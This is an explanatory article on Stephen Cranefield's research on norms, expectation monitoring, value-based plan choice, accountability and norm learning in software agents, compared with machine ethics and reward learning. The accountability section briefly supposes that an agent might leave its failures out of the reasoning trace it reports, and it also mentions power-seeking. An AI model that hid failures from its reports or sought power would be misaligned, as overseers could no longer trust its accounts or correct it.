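# Stephen Cranefield's research on norms and values in software agents, and what it offers machine ethics and AI alignment

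## Norms, expectations and the problem Cranefield set out to solve

Stephen Cranefield is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. He studies how software agents can represent and reason with the rules of the groups they act in. According to his university profile, he earned a mathematics degree from Otago and a doctorate from Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence, and joined Otago's Information Science department in 1994. He sits on the board of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. He wrote nearly all his papers with co-authors.

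In this field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system is a group of such programs that interact, such as trading programs that different firms have written and sent to the same online market. Nobody controls all of them, and each acts in its owner's interests. In *Modelling and monitoring social expectations by model checking observed histories*, a talk on his early work, Cranefield described the research topic as borrowing human social constructs, such as norms, commitments, reputation and trust, to keep some order among self-interested agents.

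### Rules that an agent can break

A norm is a rule about what agents in a group must, must not or may do, and agents can break it. A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents whose behaviour is partly governed by norms that they can represent, follow or violate. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), which includes three chapters that Cranefield co-wrote, describes norms as part of social reality, like money and ownership. People create these things by a kind of joint agreement, so norms do not physically constrain anyone.

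A hard constraint, unlike a norm, makes violations impossible. If a market's software rejects every bid above a trader's credit limit, no trader can overbid, and there is nothing to detect or punish. A constraint is the better tool wherever a designer can build one, but it requires control over the channel through which the agent acts, and it blocks an action even in the rare case where that action would be right. A norm against late payment leaves the agent free to pay late, so somebody has to notice the breach and respond to it. Cranefield and Winikoff give the practical reason for accepting this burden in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*. In an open system, they write, we can't assume any control over the agents, and it isn't reasonable to assume that all of them will follow the rules. The system therefore has to monitor behaviour and respond to violations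 with a sanction or a loss of reputation.

Most agents in this research follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires, which are its goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has adopted. In Jason, an open-source BDI platform that Cranefield's group extended, a programmer writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition for when it applies. In each cycle, the interpreter picks one pending event, finds the plans with a matching trigger, drops those whose conditions are false given the agent's current beliefs, and adopts one of the rest. It then executes one step of one intention. The beliefs, goals and plans are symbolic, so a person can read them and another program can reason over them.

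### The connection with alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with what people want and value. Cranefield's papers approach it through particular users and particular societies. In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues listed ethical questions about assistive robots for elderly people and chose to work on one of them: how to ensure that such a system is aligned with the moral, societal and legal values of its user and of society. Their answer was to let the user's values guide the choice between plans. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield treated "norm conformance" as the same task that language model researchers call value alignment. If it is the same task, two decades of work on norm-following agents apply directly to alignment, but this is true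 only to the extent that the norms themselves express what people value, which is a lot to assume.

Cranefield's work can be compared with four other approaches. Top-down machine ethics builds moral principles or rules into a machine, which then applies them to cases. Value-sensitive design identifies the values of the people a technology will affect and turns them into requirements. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Like top-down machine ethics, Cranefield's work uses written standards, and the 2017 paper draws explicitly on value-sensitive design. Some of his later work infers norms from behaviour, which makes it similar to IRL. None of the four by itself continuously checks an agent's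 conduct against a rule that people can read, and Cranefield's research on norms began with this kind of checking.

Cranefield has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI and is not known to have signed an open letter about it, so readers have to infer his position on alignment from this research. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) note increasing concern about the effects of AI systems on individuals and society but take no position on catastrophe.

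### How expectation monitoring works

An agent can get rules about what others will do from norms, from a contract with a supplier, or from noticing that a colleague always replies. Cranefield and his co-authors call all of these expectations. An expectation is a condition on future events that becomes active in a stated situation and that later events fulfil or violate. Cranefield and Winikoff argue that a learned regularity, a promise and a formal commitment have the same basic meaning when treated this way. They differ in how the expectation arises and what agents do when it is violated.

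Each rule has the form

$$\lambda \rightarrow \mathrm{Exp}\,\rho$$

where $\lambda$, the trigger, is a condition on the past and present, and $\rho$ is a constraint on the future. Both are formulas of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Cranefield (2005), in *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems*, had introduced a first language of this kind, with time intervals, and an algorithm for checking compliance at run time. The sort of rule he had in mind is richer than a single deadline. For example, once a customer has paid, the provider must send a report every week for 52 weeks or until the customer cancels.

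Suppose a robot must answer any request within two steps. The trigger is "request", and the constraint is "answer at the next step or at the one after it". The monitor reads one state of the world at a time:

| Step | What happens | Active expectation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives | Answer at the next step, or the one after | Still open |
| 2 | Nothing | Answer now, or at the next step | Still open |
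| 3, first case | The robot answers | Answer now | Fulfilled |
| 3, second case | Nothing | Answer now | Violated |

At step 1 the trigger becomes true and the expectation becomes active. Between steps the monitor updates the expectation by formula progression, which deletes whatever the current state has settled and restates the rest relative to the next state. At step 2 "answer now" has failed, so only "answer at the next step" remains, and at step 3 this becomes "answer now". If the robot had answered at step 2, the monitor would have reported fulfilment then and dropped the expectation.

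The verdicts need more care than the table suggests. Suppose an auditor runs the monitor over a complete log in which the robot answered at step 3. Read against the whole log, the formula is already true at step 1, since the answer does come in time. Yet at step 1 the robot had not done anything. Cranefield and Winikoff therefore require that fulfilment and violation rest only on what has happened so far. They write $\mathrm{Trunc}_S\,\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ follows from the history cut off at the present state", and define

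$$\mathrm{Fulf}\,\varphi \equiv \mathrm{Exp}\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Trunc}_S\,\varphi \qquad \mathrm{Viol}\,\varphi \equiv \mathrm{Exp}\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Trunc}_S\,\neg\varphi$$

When neither holds, the expectation passes to the next state in its progressed form.

Under these definitions, "The robot will eventually answer" can be fulfilled, but no finite history can violate it, because the answer might still come. A single disclosure violates "The robot will never disclose a password", but no finite run of good behaviour fulfils it. One example in the paper's introduction is a norm that every accepted request must eventually be met. Such a norm needs a deadline, because without one a monitor could never report a violation by an agent that stalls forever.

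The paper demonstrates the tool on the rule that a customer who has placed an order should not place another until paying for the first. In one history of four states, the customer orders, waits, pays and orders again, and the tool reports fulfilment at the payment. In the other, the customer places a second order before paying. The tool reports a violation in that state and also opens a new expectation for the second order, which the payment then fulfils. Each expectation is labelled with the state that created it, which keeps the two separate. The tool could not yet handle rules that refer to other expectations, and Cranefield and Winikoff left empirical tests for later. The logic is precise, but we cannot judge from two toy histories how the tool would cope with a busy system and hundreds of rules.

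Detecting a breach is of little use to an agent that cannot react to it. Ranathunga, Cranefield and Purvis (2011), in *Integrating Expectation Handling into Jason*, gave BDI agents two new built-in actions, one to start monitoring an expectation and one to stop. The monitor runs outside the agent's own reasoning and reports each fulfilment or violation back as a new belief. Since new beliefs trigger plans in Jason, a programmer can write a plan for responding to a failed expectation. In their football example, player 1 passes to player 2 and is then expected to run towards the goal until she reaches the penalty area. Player 2 is busy avoiding opponents, so she leaves the monitor to track player 1's run. If it reports fulfilment, player 2 passes the ball back, and if it reports a violation, she starts a new tactic. Every report includes the state in which the event occurred, because otherwise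 Jason would ignore a second identical belief, and the agent would miss the second of two robberies in consecutive states.

The rule in this example contains the proposition that player 1 is advancing towards the goal. Some component has to infer this from positions on the field before the monitor can use it. *Expectation and Complex Event Handling in BDI-based Intelligent Virtual Agents*, by Ranathunga and Cranefield, addresses this gap between the data a virtual world supplies and the information a BDI agent needs. The gap is also serious for alignment. A monitor can easily check "do not disclose a password" against a message log, but it can check "do not mislead the user" only after another component has judged whether a message is misleading, and any mistake in that judgement will affect the monitor's result.

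### Calling an agent to account

A monitor can report that the robot failed to answer, but not why. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (2019), Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos asked what an agent would need in order to explain itself to someone entitled to an explanation. It should understand what others expect of it, including that poor performance may bring questions and sanctions. It should be able to answer questions about its past decisions, argue about them at length, and change its plans, norms or values as a result. Where its actions affect people, it should also track which human values matter most to them.

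Cranefield and colleagues formalise only the duty to answer, which has the same structure as the robot rule. Whenever the account-taker asks a question within an agreed scope, the agent is obliged to send a valid reply before a deadline. The agreement also fixes how far back questions may go, and so how long the agent must keep its records. Cranefield and colleagues propose testing a reply's validity against the trace, a record of the agent's reasoning that must include failed plans and rejected options. The answer must follow from the relevant part of the trace, and the reply must give reasons, at least some of which are necessary for the answer to follow. If the trace contains no answer, a reply saying so is valid.

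This is a demanding standard, and it suits BDI agents, whose reasoning can be logged as a set of facts. It also assumes that the trace is accurate. An agent that performs well because it fears sanctions has some motive to keep its failures out of the record, and nothing in the definition prevents it from doing so. Cranefield and Oren later describe how to tell whether an account soundly explains the behaviour that others observed as an open problem.

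The two accountability papers more deliberately set aside another difficulty, the possibility that agents seek power. The political scientist Mark Bovens argues that holding governments to account helps to control them, prevent concentrations of power, and make them learn. In 2019 Cranefield and colleagues applied the reasons of control and learning to software but left out power, "assuming that our agents are not power-seeking". The 2026 paper still describes preventing concentrations of power as probably less relevant to multi-agent systems than to human society. This is reasonable for the agents they had in mind, but many alignment researchers regard power-seeking by capable AI systems as a central danger and would want an argument for the assumption.

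### What a monitor cannot find

A monitor finds breaches of written expectations in events it can recognise, but it does not show that the expectations are good. Cranefield and Oren's invented earthquake scenario illustrates this, although they use it to argue for accountability. A supply robot reroutes to make way for a rescue, meets a hazard missing from its map, and arrives hours late, while the condition of the wounded worsens. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norm allows such a request only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The robot had obeyed the rule, so a monitor checking that rule would have found no violation.

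The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all the robots and orders maintenance postponed to allow more frequent mapping flights. A few days later several mapping drones stop working. A second inquiry traces this to the skipped maintenance, and a new norm requires operators to consult a technician first. The accountability process thus corrected a bad norm, then a problem caused by that correction. Both times it started because a person saw an outcome and judged it to be bad, a judgement that was not written in any of the robots' rules.

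## Choosing plans by a user's values, compared with machine ethics and value-sensitive design

A designer can try to build standards like the earthquake operator's into the agent itself. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield and colleagues describe a BDI agent that compares plans by their effects on things its user cares about, such as health and money, and chooses the plan that leaves those things in the best overall state.

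A value, in this work, is a broad and lasting concern by which a person compares situations. For example, someone comparing meals by health would rank salad above pizza. The paper draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that people share one basic set of values but differ in the priority they give to each. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values support each other and opposite ones, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. Because people's values stay fairly stable over their lives, Cranefield and colleagues argue that values give an agent a steadier basis for decisions than separate rules for every situation, and that a user can learn to predict its decisions. They give the example of a dieter who eats cake on his birthday but, because he still values health, walks to the shop to buy it.

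### How the agent picks a meal

In the paper's scenario, a care robot must order and serve a meal to an elderly user. The programmer sets out the options in a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans, of which the agent needs only one, and each plan branches into sub-goals, all of which the agent must achieve in order. The top goal, that the user eats, has a single plan with three sub-goals: choosing a meal, preparing it and consuming it. The choices are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop, and cheaper but less sustainable pizza from a multinational chain.

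The programmer also labels plans with their effects on four values. Choosing pizza adds 20 to desire, for instance, and eating it takes 5 from health. Adding up the labels along each route gives the total effect of each meal:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
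| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The local pizza's figures for health and sustainability are averages over good and bad weather, which are equally likely. Good weather allows a walk to the shop, and bad weather means driving.

Each value $v$ has a fixed target $T(v)$ and a current state $S(v)$, the level at which the user now enjoys it. The state decays when nothing promotes the value, so a neglected value becomes more urgent. Each value also has a salience $\mathrm{sal}(v,g)$, which is its importance to the goal $g$. The agent looks for the plans that minimise

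$$\sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{sal}(v,g)\times\bigl(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\bigr)^2$$

where $V$ is the set of values. The sum is a penalty for falling short. Because of the square, large shortfalls dominate: with a target of 100, raising a value from 20 to 30 removes 1,500 from the penalty, but raising it from 80 to 90 removes only 300. A value at or above its target adds nothing.

The agent can't make these choices one at a time, since a robot that has chosen a frozen meal must not then go out for pizza. A pre-processing step translates the whole tree into constraints for an external solver, which the agent calls at run time. The agent follows the route the solver returns because each plan has an extra condition that allows its use only if the solver picked it. This requires no changes to the Jason platform, but the agent can't change its plans while running.

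For the meal scenario, the solver handled 194 variables and 370 constraints in about 0.23 seconds, averaged over ten runs. The test used one invented scenario and no human subjects, and Cranefield and colleagues left scalability and wider use to future work.

### Checking the meal example

In the paper's main test, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. Desire starts at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. Anyone can check this by applying the printed formula to the state after each meal, with every salience set to 1:

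| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,500 | 400 | 6,400 | 9,300 |
| Frozen meal | 0 | 1,600 | 729 | 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 0 | 3,600 | 441 | 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 0 | 2,809 | 1,600 | 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| Chain pizza | 0 | 3,025 | 900 | 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest penalty of the four plans. The local pizza has the third lowest, which is higher than the penalty before eating. Whatever the saliences (the weights given to the values), the frozen meal would do at least as well as the pizza, because it is better on three of the four values. The pizza is better only on desire, which is already above its target and so does not affect the penalty.

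The paper doesn't contain enough to show where the mismatch arose, but it gives the formula, the effects and the starting state, so a reader can find the mismatch by hand. Nobody could check a neural network's choice of meal this way. Even so, using an explicit model did not prevent either a wrong result or a wrong description of the model from being published.

### What the formula leaves to the designer

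A programmer assigns all the numbers, and small changes in them can decide the outcome. If the programmer had judged toast neutral for health instead of giving it −10, toast's penalty would have been 6,541 and it would have narrowly beaten the frozen meal. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily measure values directly, and they offer no procedure for choosing scores such as toast's −10. Following Schwartz, they also require that opposed values not both be important at once. The formula does not enforce this, so whoever assigns the numbers must ensure it.

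A weighted sum also lets the agent trade any value for any other. From the starting state above, a ten-point gain in sustainability offsets a 13-point loss of health. That may be acceptable for a meal, but the robot should not weigh a nut allergy against the price of a taxi. The programmer can exclude a dangerous plan through the condition that specifies when the plan applies, but that condition is an ordinary hard rule, and someone has to foresee the need for it.

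The cut-off at the target has odder effects, because a user whose health stands at 120 could eat a meal that lowers it by 20 points without penalty. Surplus health is surely worth keeping, though ignoring a surplus makes some sense for treats, since a person who has had plenty can do without another. The model allows other functions of the shortfall, so a designer could repair this, but would then have one more choice to make by hand.

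### Ranked principles instead of sums

Top-down machine ethics usually avoids such trading by ranking principles. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a BDI agent that selects plans according to a given ethical policy. They formally verified, by mathematically checking a model of the program, that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available given its beliefs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting system, Ethan, as meant for exceptional circumstances. The designers assume that earlier testing or verification has already secured ethical behaviour in normal operation.

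*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) includes the case of an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. The policy ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, a field with people in it, a field under power lines and an empty public road. The agent prefers plans that violate the fewest and least serious principles. A model checker, which explores every possible execution of a model, covered all combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

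The policy ranks outcomes without using quantities, so landing among people is worse than landing on the road, however expensive the road is. The meal formula lacks this protection. But the ranking is crude, because a scratched fence and a severed power line both count as damage to property. Ranking seems better for emergencies, where a few outcomes are plainly worse than the rest, and the weighted sum for daily choices such as meals, where nearly everything is a matter of degree.

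Verification would have helped the meal agent too. A designer could require that the agent never pick a meal when another is at least as good on every value still short of its target and better on at least one of them. The reported choice of local pizza fails that requirement. Passing it would show only that the program follows its formula. Dennis and Fisher separate this kind of check from validation, which checks whether the designers chose the right ethical rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposed form of validation, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's answers to dilemmas with an ethicist's. For the meal agent, it would be more useful to compare its choices with what its user would have chosen after some thought.

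Another branch of machine ethics uses values to decide when an agent should break a norm. The agent builds arguments for and against each action, each based on a value, and an argument can't defeat one based on a higher-ranked value. Suppose a car can avoid a fallen cyclist only by crossing a solid line. The rule against crossing exists for safety, but here crossing is safer, so the agent can justify breaking the rule and look for the least harmful way to do it. The 2017 meal agent can't reason like this because its formula contains values but no norms. Cranefield's expectation monitors can detect a breach but can't judge whether it was justified. An agent would need to handle both norms and values. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues are working on the first in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, which looks at how to build BDI agents that treat norms as flexible constraints they can violate.

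### Whose values, and who checks them

Value-sensitive design starts earlier, with the people a technology will affect. Cranefield and colleagues adopt one of its tools, the value hierarchy of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The hierarchy has abstract values at the top, norms or more concrete values below them, and design requirements at the bottom. Each item exists for the sake of the one above it. In the meal scenario, the robot aims to serve a sustainable meal for the sake of sustainability, which the user values and which serves what Schwartz calls self-transcendence, or concern beyond oneself. A designer can follow these links down to see which requirements follow from a value, or up to see why a requirement is there.

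The hierarchy organises values that somebody has already identified. In the scenario the researchers supplied them, and consulting elderly people might have changed the values as well as the numbers. One of the concrete values is "follow user's decision", which the formula represents as desire and weighs against health, wealth and sustainability. When desire is above its target, the user's wish for pizza has no effect, and by the printed formula the robot serves a frozen meal. Many competent adults would say that their decision about dinner should settle the question. If they are right, the user's decision shouldn't be weighed against other values, and adjusting the weights wouldn't fix the problem.

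Consultation also has limits, as a smart home example from Dennis and Fisher shows. The home's controller followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, because the lights use electricity. They then considered a fire at night, when people would need the lights on to see their way out. The controller ruled out the evacuation because it treated the lights as a bad consequence used as the means to a good one.

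Each line of that model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it without noticing the result. They conclude that approval by the people affected cannot replace verification. The system's designers could not at first agree on a remedy, though they now lean towards treating the electricity used as a later side effect of the lights. A weighted sum would have got the family out of the house, since 10 minus 1 is well above zero, but only because it lets one value outweigh another, which is also what makes the meal formula worrying for allergies.

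Dennis and Fisher also consider systems that learn a user's values over time and then store them symbolically. Such a system could re-check itself against standard scenarios after each change and report when a user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. The meal agent's targets and saliences would suit this kind of checking, since a program can read and re-test them.

### Reading a program and testing it

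People can read a BDI agent's plans but may still be unable to test everything the agent might do. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts the ways such a program can run. If the agent gives up after a failure, a goal with two plans, A and B, of one action each has four possible runs, since the agent tries either A or B and either succeeds or fails. BDI agents normally respond to a failure by trying another plan, which gives six runs: A works; B works; A fails, then B works; B fails, then A works; A fails, then B fails; or B fails, then A fails.

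In general, if a goal has $j$ plans and each can fail in $n$ ways, the goal can fail in $j!\,n^j$ ways, because every plan must fail and the agent may try them in any order. These numbers feed into the count for the next level up, so the totals grow extremely fast:

| Program | Successful runs without recovery | Successful runs with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 21 goals, 62 actions | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹² |
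| 91 goals, 363 actions | 1,594,323 | about 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Workflow at the carmaker Daimler, 57 goals | 294,912 | about 10¹² to 3 × 10²⁰ |

The range for Daimler's system, a real industrial application, depends on the number of actions assumed in its lowest-level plans. For comparison, a conventional program of 62 statements without loops has at most about 7 × 10⁹ paths. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system is infeasible.

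Switching off recovery would reduce the numbers but remove much of the reason for using such agents. In the 91-goal program, if each action has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the top goal fails 72 per cent of the time without recovery and 0.81 per cent of the time with it.

Covering every path is a very strict standard. A weaker one, which requires fewer tests, is to exercise every branch of the program at least once. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, found that this would take 141 tests for the 62-action program. However, software engineers generally treat branch coverage as a minimum, and an agent's behaviour can depend on what it has already tried, so a plan that works at the first attempt may misbehave after two failures. Model checking can cover many runs together, though in 2014 it could handle only quite small agent systems.

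Cranefield and colleagues specify that if the route the solver picked fails, the meal agent should pursue the goal again without being bound by the solver's choices. Unless the programmer arranges another call to the solver, Jason's ordinary plan selection then takes over, and the user's values no longer guide the choice. Most of the possible runs arise from failures, so most of what such an agent might do could fall outside the value-sensitive part of the design.

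### Explaining a choice by values

Cranefield and his three co-authors had hoped that values would help agents explain themselves, but left the mechanism for later work. Winikoff and the other two co-authors took up the problem with Galina Sidorenko in a 2021 journal article. *Why Bad Coffee?* extends BDI agents with "valuings", the psychologist Bertram Malle's term for positive or negative attitudes to an action or its outcome. In the paper's example, a visiting academic can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a colleague's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop.

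When someone asks why the agent did something, the program goes back through the goal tree and the record of actions. At each choice that led to the action, it collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others that remained. It can also add the goal being pursued, earlier attempts that failed, and "links", which are steps taken to make a later step possible. The explanation for the trip to the shop might be that there was money, the colleague was out, and the agent preferred shop coffee to the kitchen's.

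In a first survey, 109 people recruited online each ranked five explanations of the coffee decision. They preferred those that combined valuings with beliefs, or that compared the chosen coffee concretely with the alternatives. The bare statement that this was the best coffee available did worst in two of the three groups. The second survey concerned a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports this survey in more detail. The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high if it included a valuing, 2.3 times as high if it included beliefs, and 1.7 times as high if it included desires. Links lowered the odds, but only one explanation contained any, and it was also the longest.

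These results are good evidence about which explanations people like, but neither survey tested whether an explanation helped anyone notice a bad decision. In the pizza example, the explanation "I chose the local pizza because it is one of the meals you want most" is true, and it appeals to a valuing, as people prefer. But the formula gave the user's desire no weight in that situation, so the explanation would hide the error.

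An explanation can expose such an error only if it comes from the computation that produced the choice. Work from 2026 is moving in this direction. *AgentSpeaX* criticises earlier methods that generate explanations alongside the agent's execution instead of directly from it. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, answers questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" using an agent's plans, their conditions and a trace of what the agent did. If someone used this method to ask the meal agent why it chose the local pizza rather than the frozen meal, they would probably learn that the pizza plan's condition was true because the solver had selected it. To find out why the solver selected it, they would have to examine the penalties.

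## Learning norms by watching behaviour, compared with learning rewards

In the systems described so far, a programmer wrote the expectations and set the value weights by hand. But when an agent joins an existing group, the group's rules may be unwritten, or may have changed since they were written down. Norm identification means working out which norms hold in a group by watching its members. Cranefield's earlier work with Savarimuthu looked for events that tend to come before a sanction, which reveals little where agents rarely misbehave. Oren and Meneguzzi looked for states that agents always reach or always avoid, which goes wrong once some agents break the rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) combined the two ideas to learn from both compliance and violation.

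### How evidence for a norm builds up

The method treats the world as a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions. An agent's plan is a route from a start to a destination. The observer begins with a list of candidate norms written in temporal logic, the kind of notation Cranefield's monitors use. A candidate can require or forbid agents to visit a certain point anywhere on their route. It can also apply only after an agent reaches a given point, and then require or forbid the agent to visit a particular point, either next or at some later time.

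The observer compares each candidate $n$ with the hypothesis that there is no norm at all. After seeing new behaviour $D$, it updates the odds:

$$O(n \mid D) = O(n) \times \frac{p(D \mid n)}{p(D \mid \text{no norm})}$$

Cranefield and colleagues use odds because several norms can hold at once, so the candidates' probabilities need not add up to one.

To calculate the fraction, the observer needs a model of how agents choose routes. In the paper's model, an agent lists the routes to its goal and decides whether to comply with the norm. If it complies, it drops the routes that violate the norm. It then picks at random from those that remain.

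In an invented example, two routes lead to a station, one by the road and one through a garden, and the candidate norm prohibits the garden. Without a norm, travellers are equally likely to take either route. If the norm exists, they choose to comply 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pick a route at random. The probability of taking the road is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

| Observed choice | Probability if the norm holds | Probability with no norm | Effect on the odds |
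|---|---|---|---|
| Road (permitted) | 0.95 | 0.5 | × 1.9 |
| Garden (prohibited) | 0.05 | 0.5 | × 0.1 |

Ignoring sanctions, five trips by road multiply the odds by 1.9⁵, or about 24.8. Four trips by road and one through the garden multiply them by only about 1.3. The paper's experiments start with odds of 0.5, so the final odds would be about 12.4 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. In the second case, "no norm" would still be more likely than the norm.

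Sanctions can turn a violation from evidence against a norm into good evidence for it. In the experiments, other agents notice 99 per cent of violations and sanction 99 per cent of those they notice. There is also a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody punishes an agent for an unrelated reason. A rebuke in the garden is therefore about 98 times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. Together, the trip and the rebuke multiply the odds that the norm exists by about 9.8. If nobody reacts, the trip multiplies the odds by about 0.002.

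### How well the 2016 method worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 points with seven real norms. The learner watched other agents travel and then adopted the highest-ranked candidates, even those less likely than "no norm", in order to be cautious. Since different norms can permit the same routes, the researchers scored behaviour. Precision is the share of the learner's own routes that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant routes that the learner would still consider taking. These are the averages over 50 runs, after 20 observations that included sanctions:

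| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 64.8% | 95.5% | 67.4% | 85.1% |
| Data mining (from sanctions) | 45.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Plan recognition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Bayesian method clearly beat both baselines, but the real norms were written in the method's own norm language, which may have helped it. Cranefield and colleagues say the baselines failed because they inferred too many norms. That explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred about 27 norms. It doesn't fit data mining at the lower violation rate, which inferred about 8, fewer than the 18 the Bayesian method adopted.

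A precision of 65 per cent still means that about a third of the learner's routes broke a real norm. With 1 per cent violations, precision was 63 per cent after one observation, while recall rose from 43 to 96 per cent over the next nineteen observations. The learner mostly found out which routes it had been avoiding unnecessarily. It barely improved at avoiding violations, which we would care about more for alignment.

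### Searching an unlimited set of norms

The 2016 method scores every candidate on a finite list, which had 1,932 entries in the travel test. A finite list can't cover norms that may have any number of conditions, such as "after a red block goes here and then a green one goes there, put the next block in zone 2". In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) replaced the list with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building expressions in which each rule has a probability. Their grammar produces "no norm" half the time. It makes long conditions less probable than short ones, and specific terms such as "red" less probable than "any colour". The observer therefore starts with a preference for simple norms.

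They searched this language using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, a kind of guided random walk. The program generates a norm from the grammar, then proposes a change by replacing a random part of it with a newly generated one. It calculates a ratio from how probable the old and new norms are under the grammar, how well each explains the observations, and how likely the program was to propose the change. If the ratio is at least 1, the program moves to the new norm. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, which lets it escape from a mediocre norm whose neighbours are all worse. Cranefield and Dhiman adapted this search from work on generating computer programs, and added a penalty for norms that explain the behaviour no better than "no norm" does. Given enough steps, the program should visit each norm in proportion to its probability.

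Their main test used a simulated robot arm that clears five blocks from part of a table divided into three zones. One hidden norm governed where the blocks could go. After the robot put a red block in zone 1, the next block had to go in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. The researchers varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from never to 55 per cent of the time, and ran three trials at each rate.

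At violation rates of up to 25 per cent, the norm with the highest calculated probability was the true one or an equivalent. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes the most probable answer, which is reasonable because a rule that agents often ignore has little visible effect on their behaviour. When the learner adopted the norm that the search visited most often, precision ranged from 77 to 98 per cent and recall from 88 to 98 per cent. These figures are much better than those from the travel test, but they cover only one norm in one small task. On the travel test, the new method did about as well as the old one with 1 per cent violations and somewhat worse with 30 per cent.

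The random walks did not converge. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten per trial and used a standard statistic that should fall towards 1 as the walks come to agree. On average, it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The search was good at finding a likely norm, but the learner couldn't treat the share of visits as a reliable measure of its confidence. An agent would need such a measure to decide when to ask a person about a rule.

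Both methods also need a lot of information in advance. The 2016 observer knows the possible plans and can infer each traveller's start and destination. If it wrongly believed that a blocked path was open, it could mistake everyone's avoidance of that path for a norm. The 2021 observer knows, or has accurately estimated, how often the robot ignores norms. In both cases the designer fixes the language used to express norms. The robot grammar describes only colours, shapes, zones and the order of moves, so the learner could not learn "keep blocks away from the person's hands", however much it observed.

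### Inferring rewards instead

Inverse reinforcement learning uses similar evidence but infers a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen. The designer describes the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. The learner then receives recordings of a demonstrator's behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best or nearly the best available. A planning program then works out how to get as much of that reward as possible.

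Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, designed a case in which standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fails. A care robot should help a person only while that person consents. The person occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot must remember the latest signal. In standard IRL, the reward and the best action depend only on the current step. Between signals, the current state contains no record of consent, so no reward of this kind can produce the right behaviour. In each of 500 trials, the robot trained by IRL did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin. A norm in temporal logic can directly require the robot to give care after consent until the person withdraws it, and to give none after withdrawal until the person consents again.

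The obvious objection is that the designer could add "current consent" to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer would have to know which parts of the past matter, which is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. This answer works well for norms that nobody anticipated, but less well for consent, which any designer of a care robot ought to think of. Kasenberg and colleagues also didn't make a norm learner find the consent rule. They wrote the rule themselves to produce the demonstrations, and acknowledge that searching for it would take a long time. The experiment shows a limit of standard IRL, but it doesn't show norm learning succeeding where IRL failed.

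### Several explanations for the same behaviour

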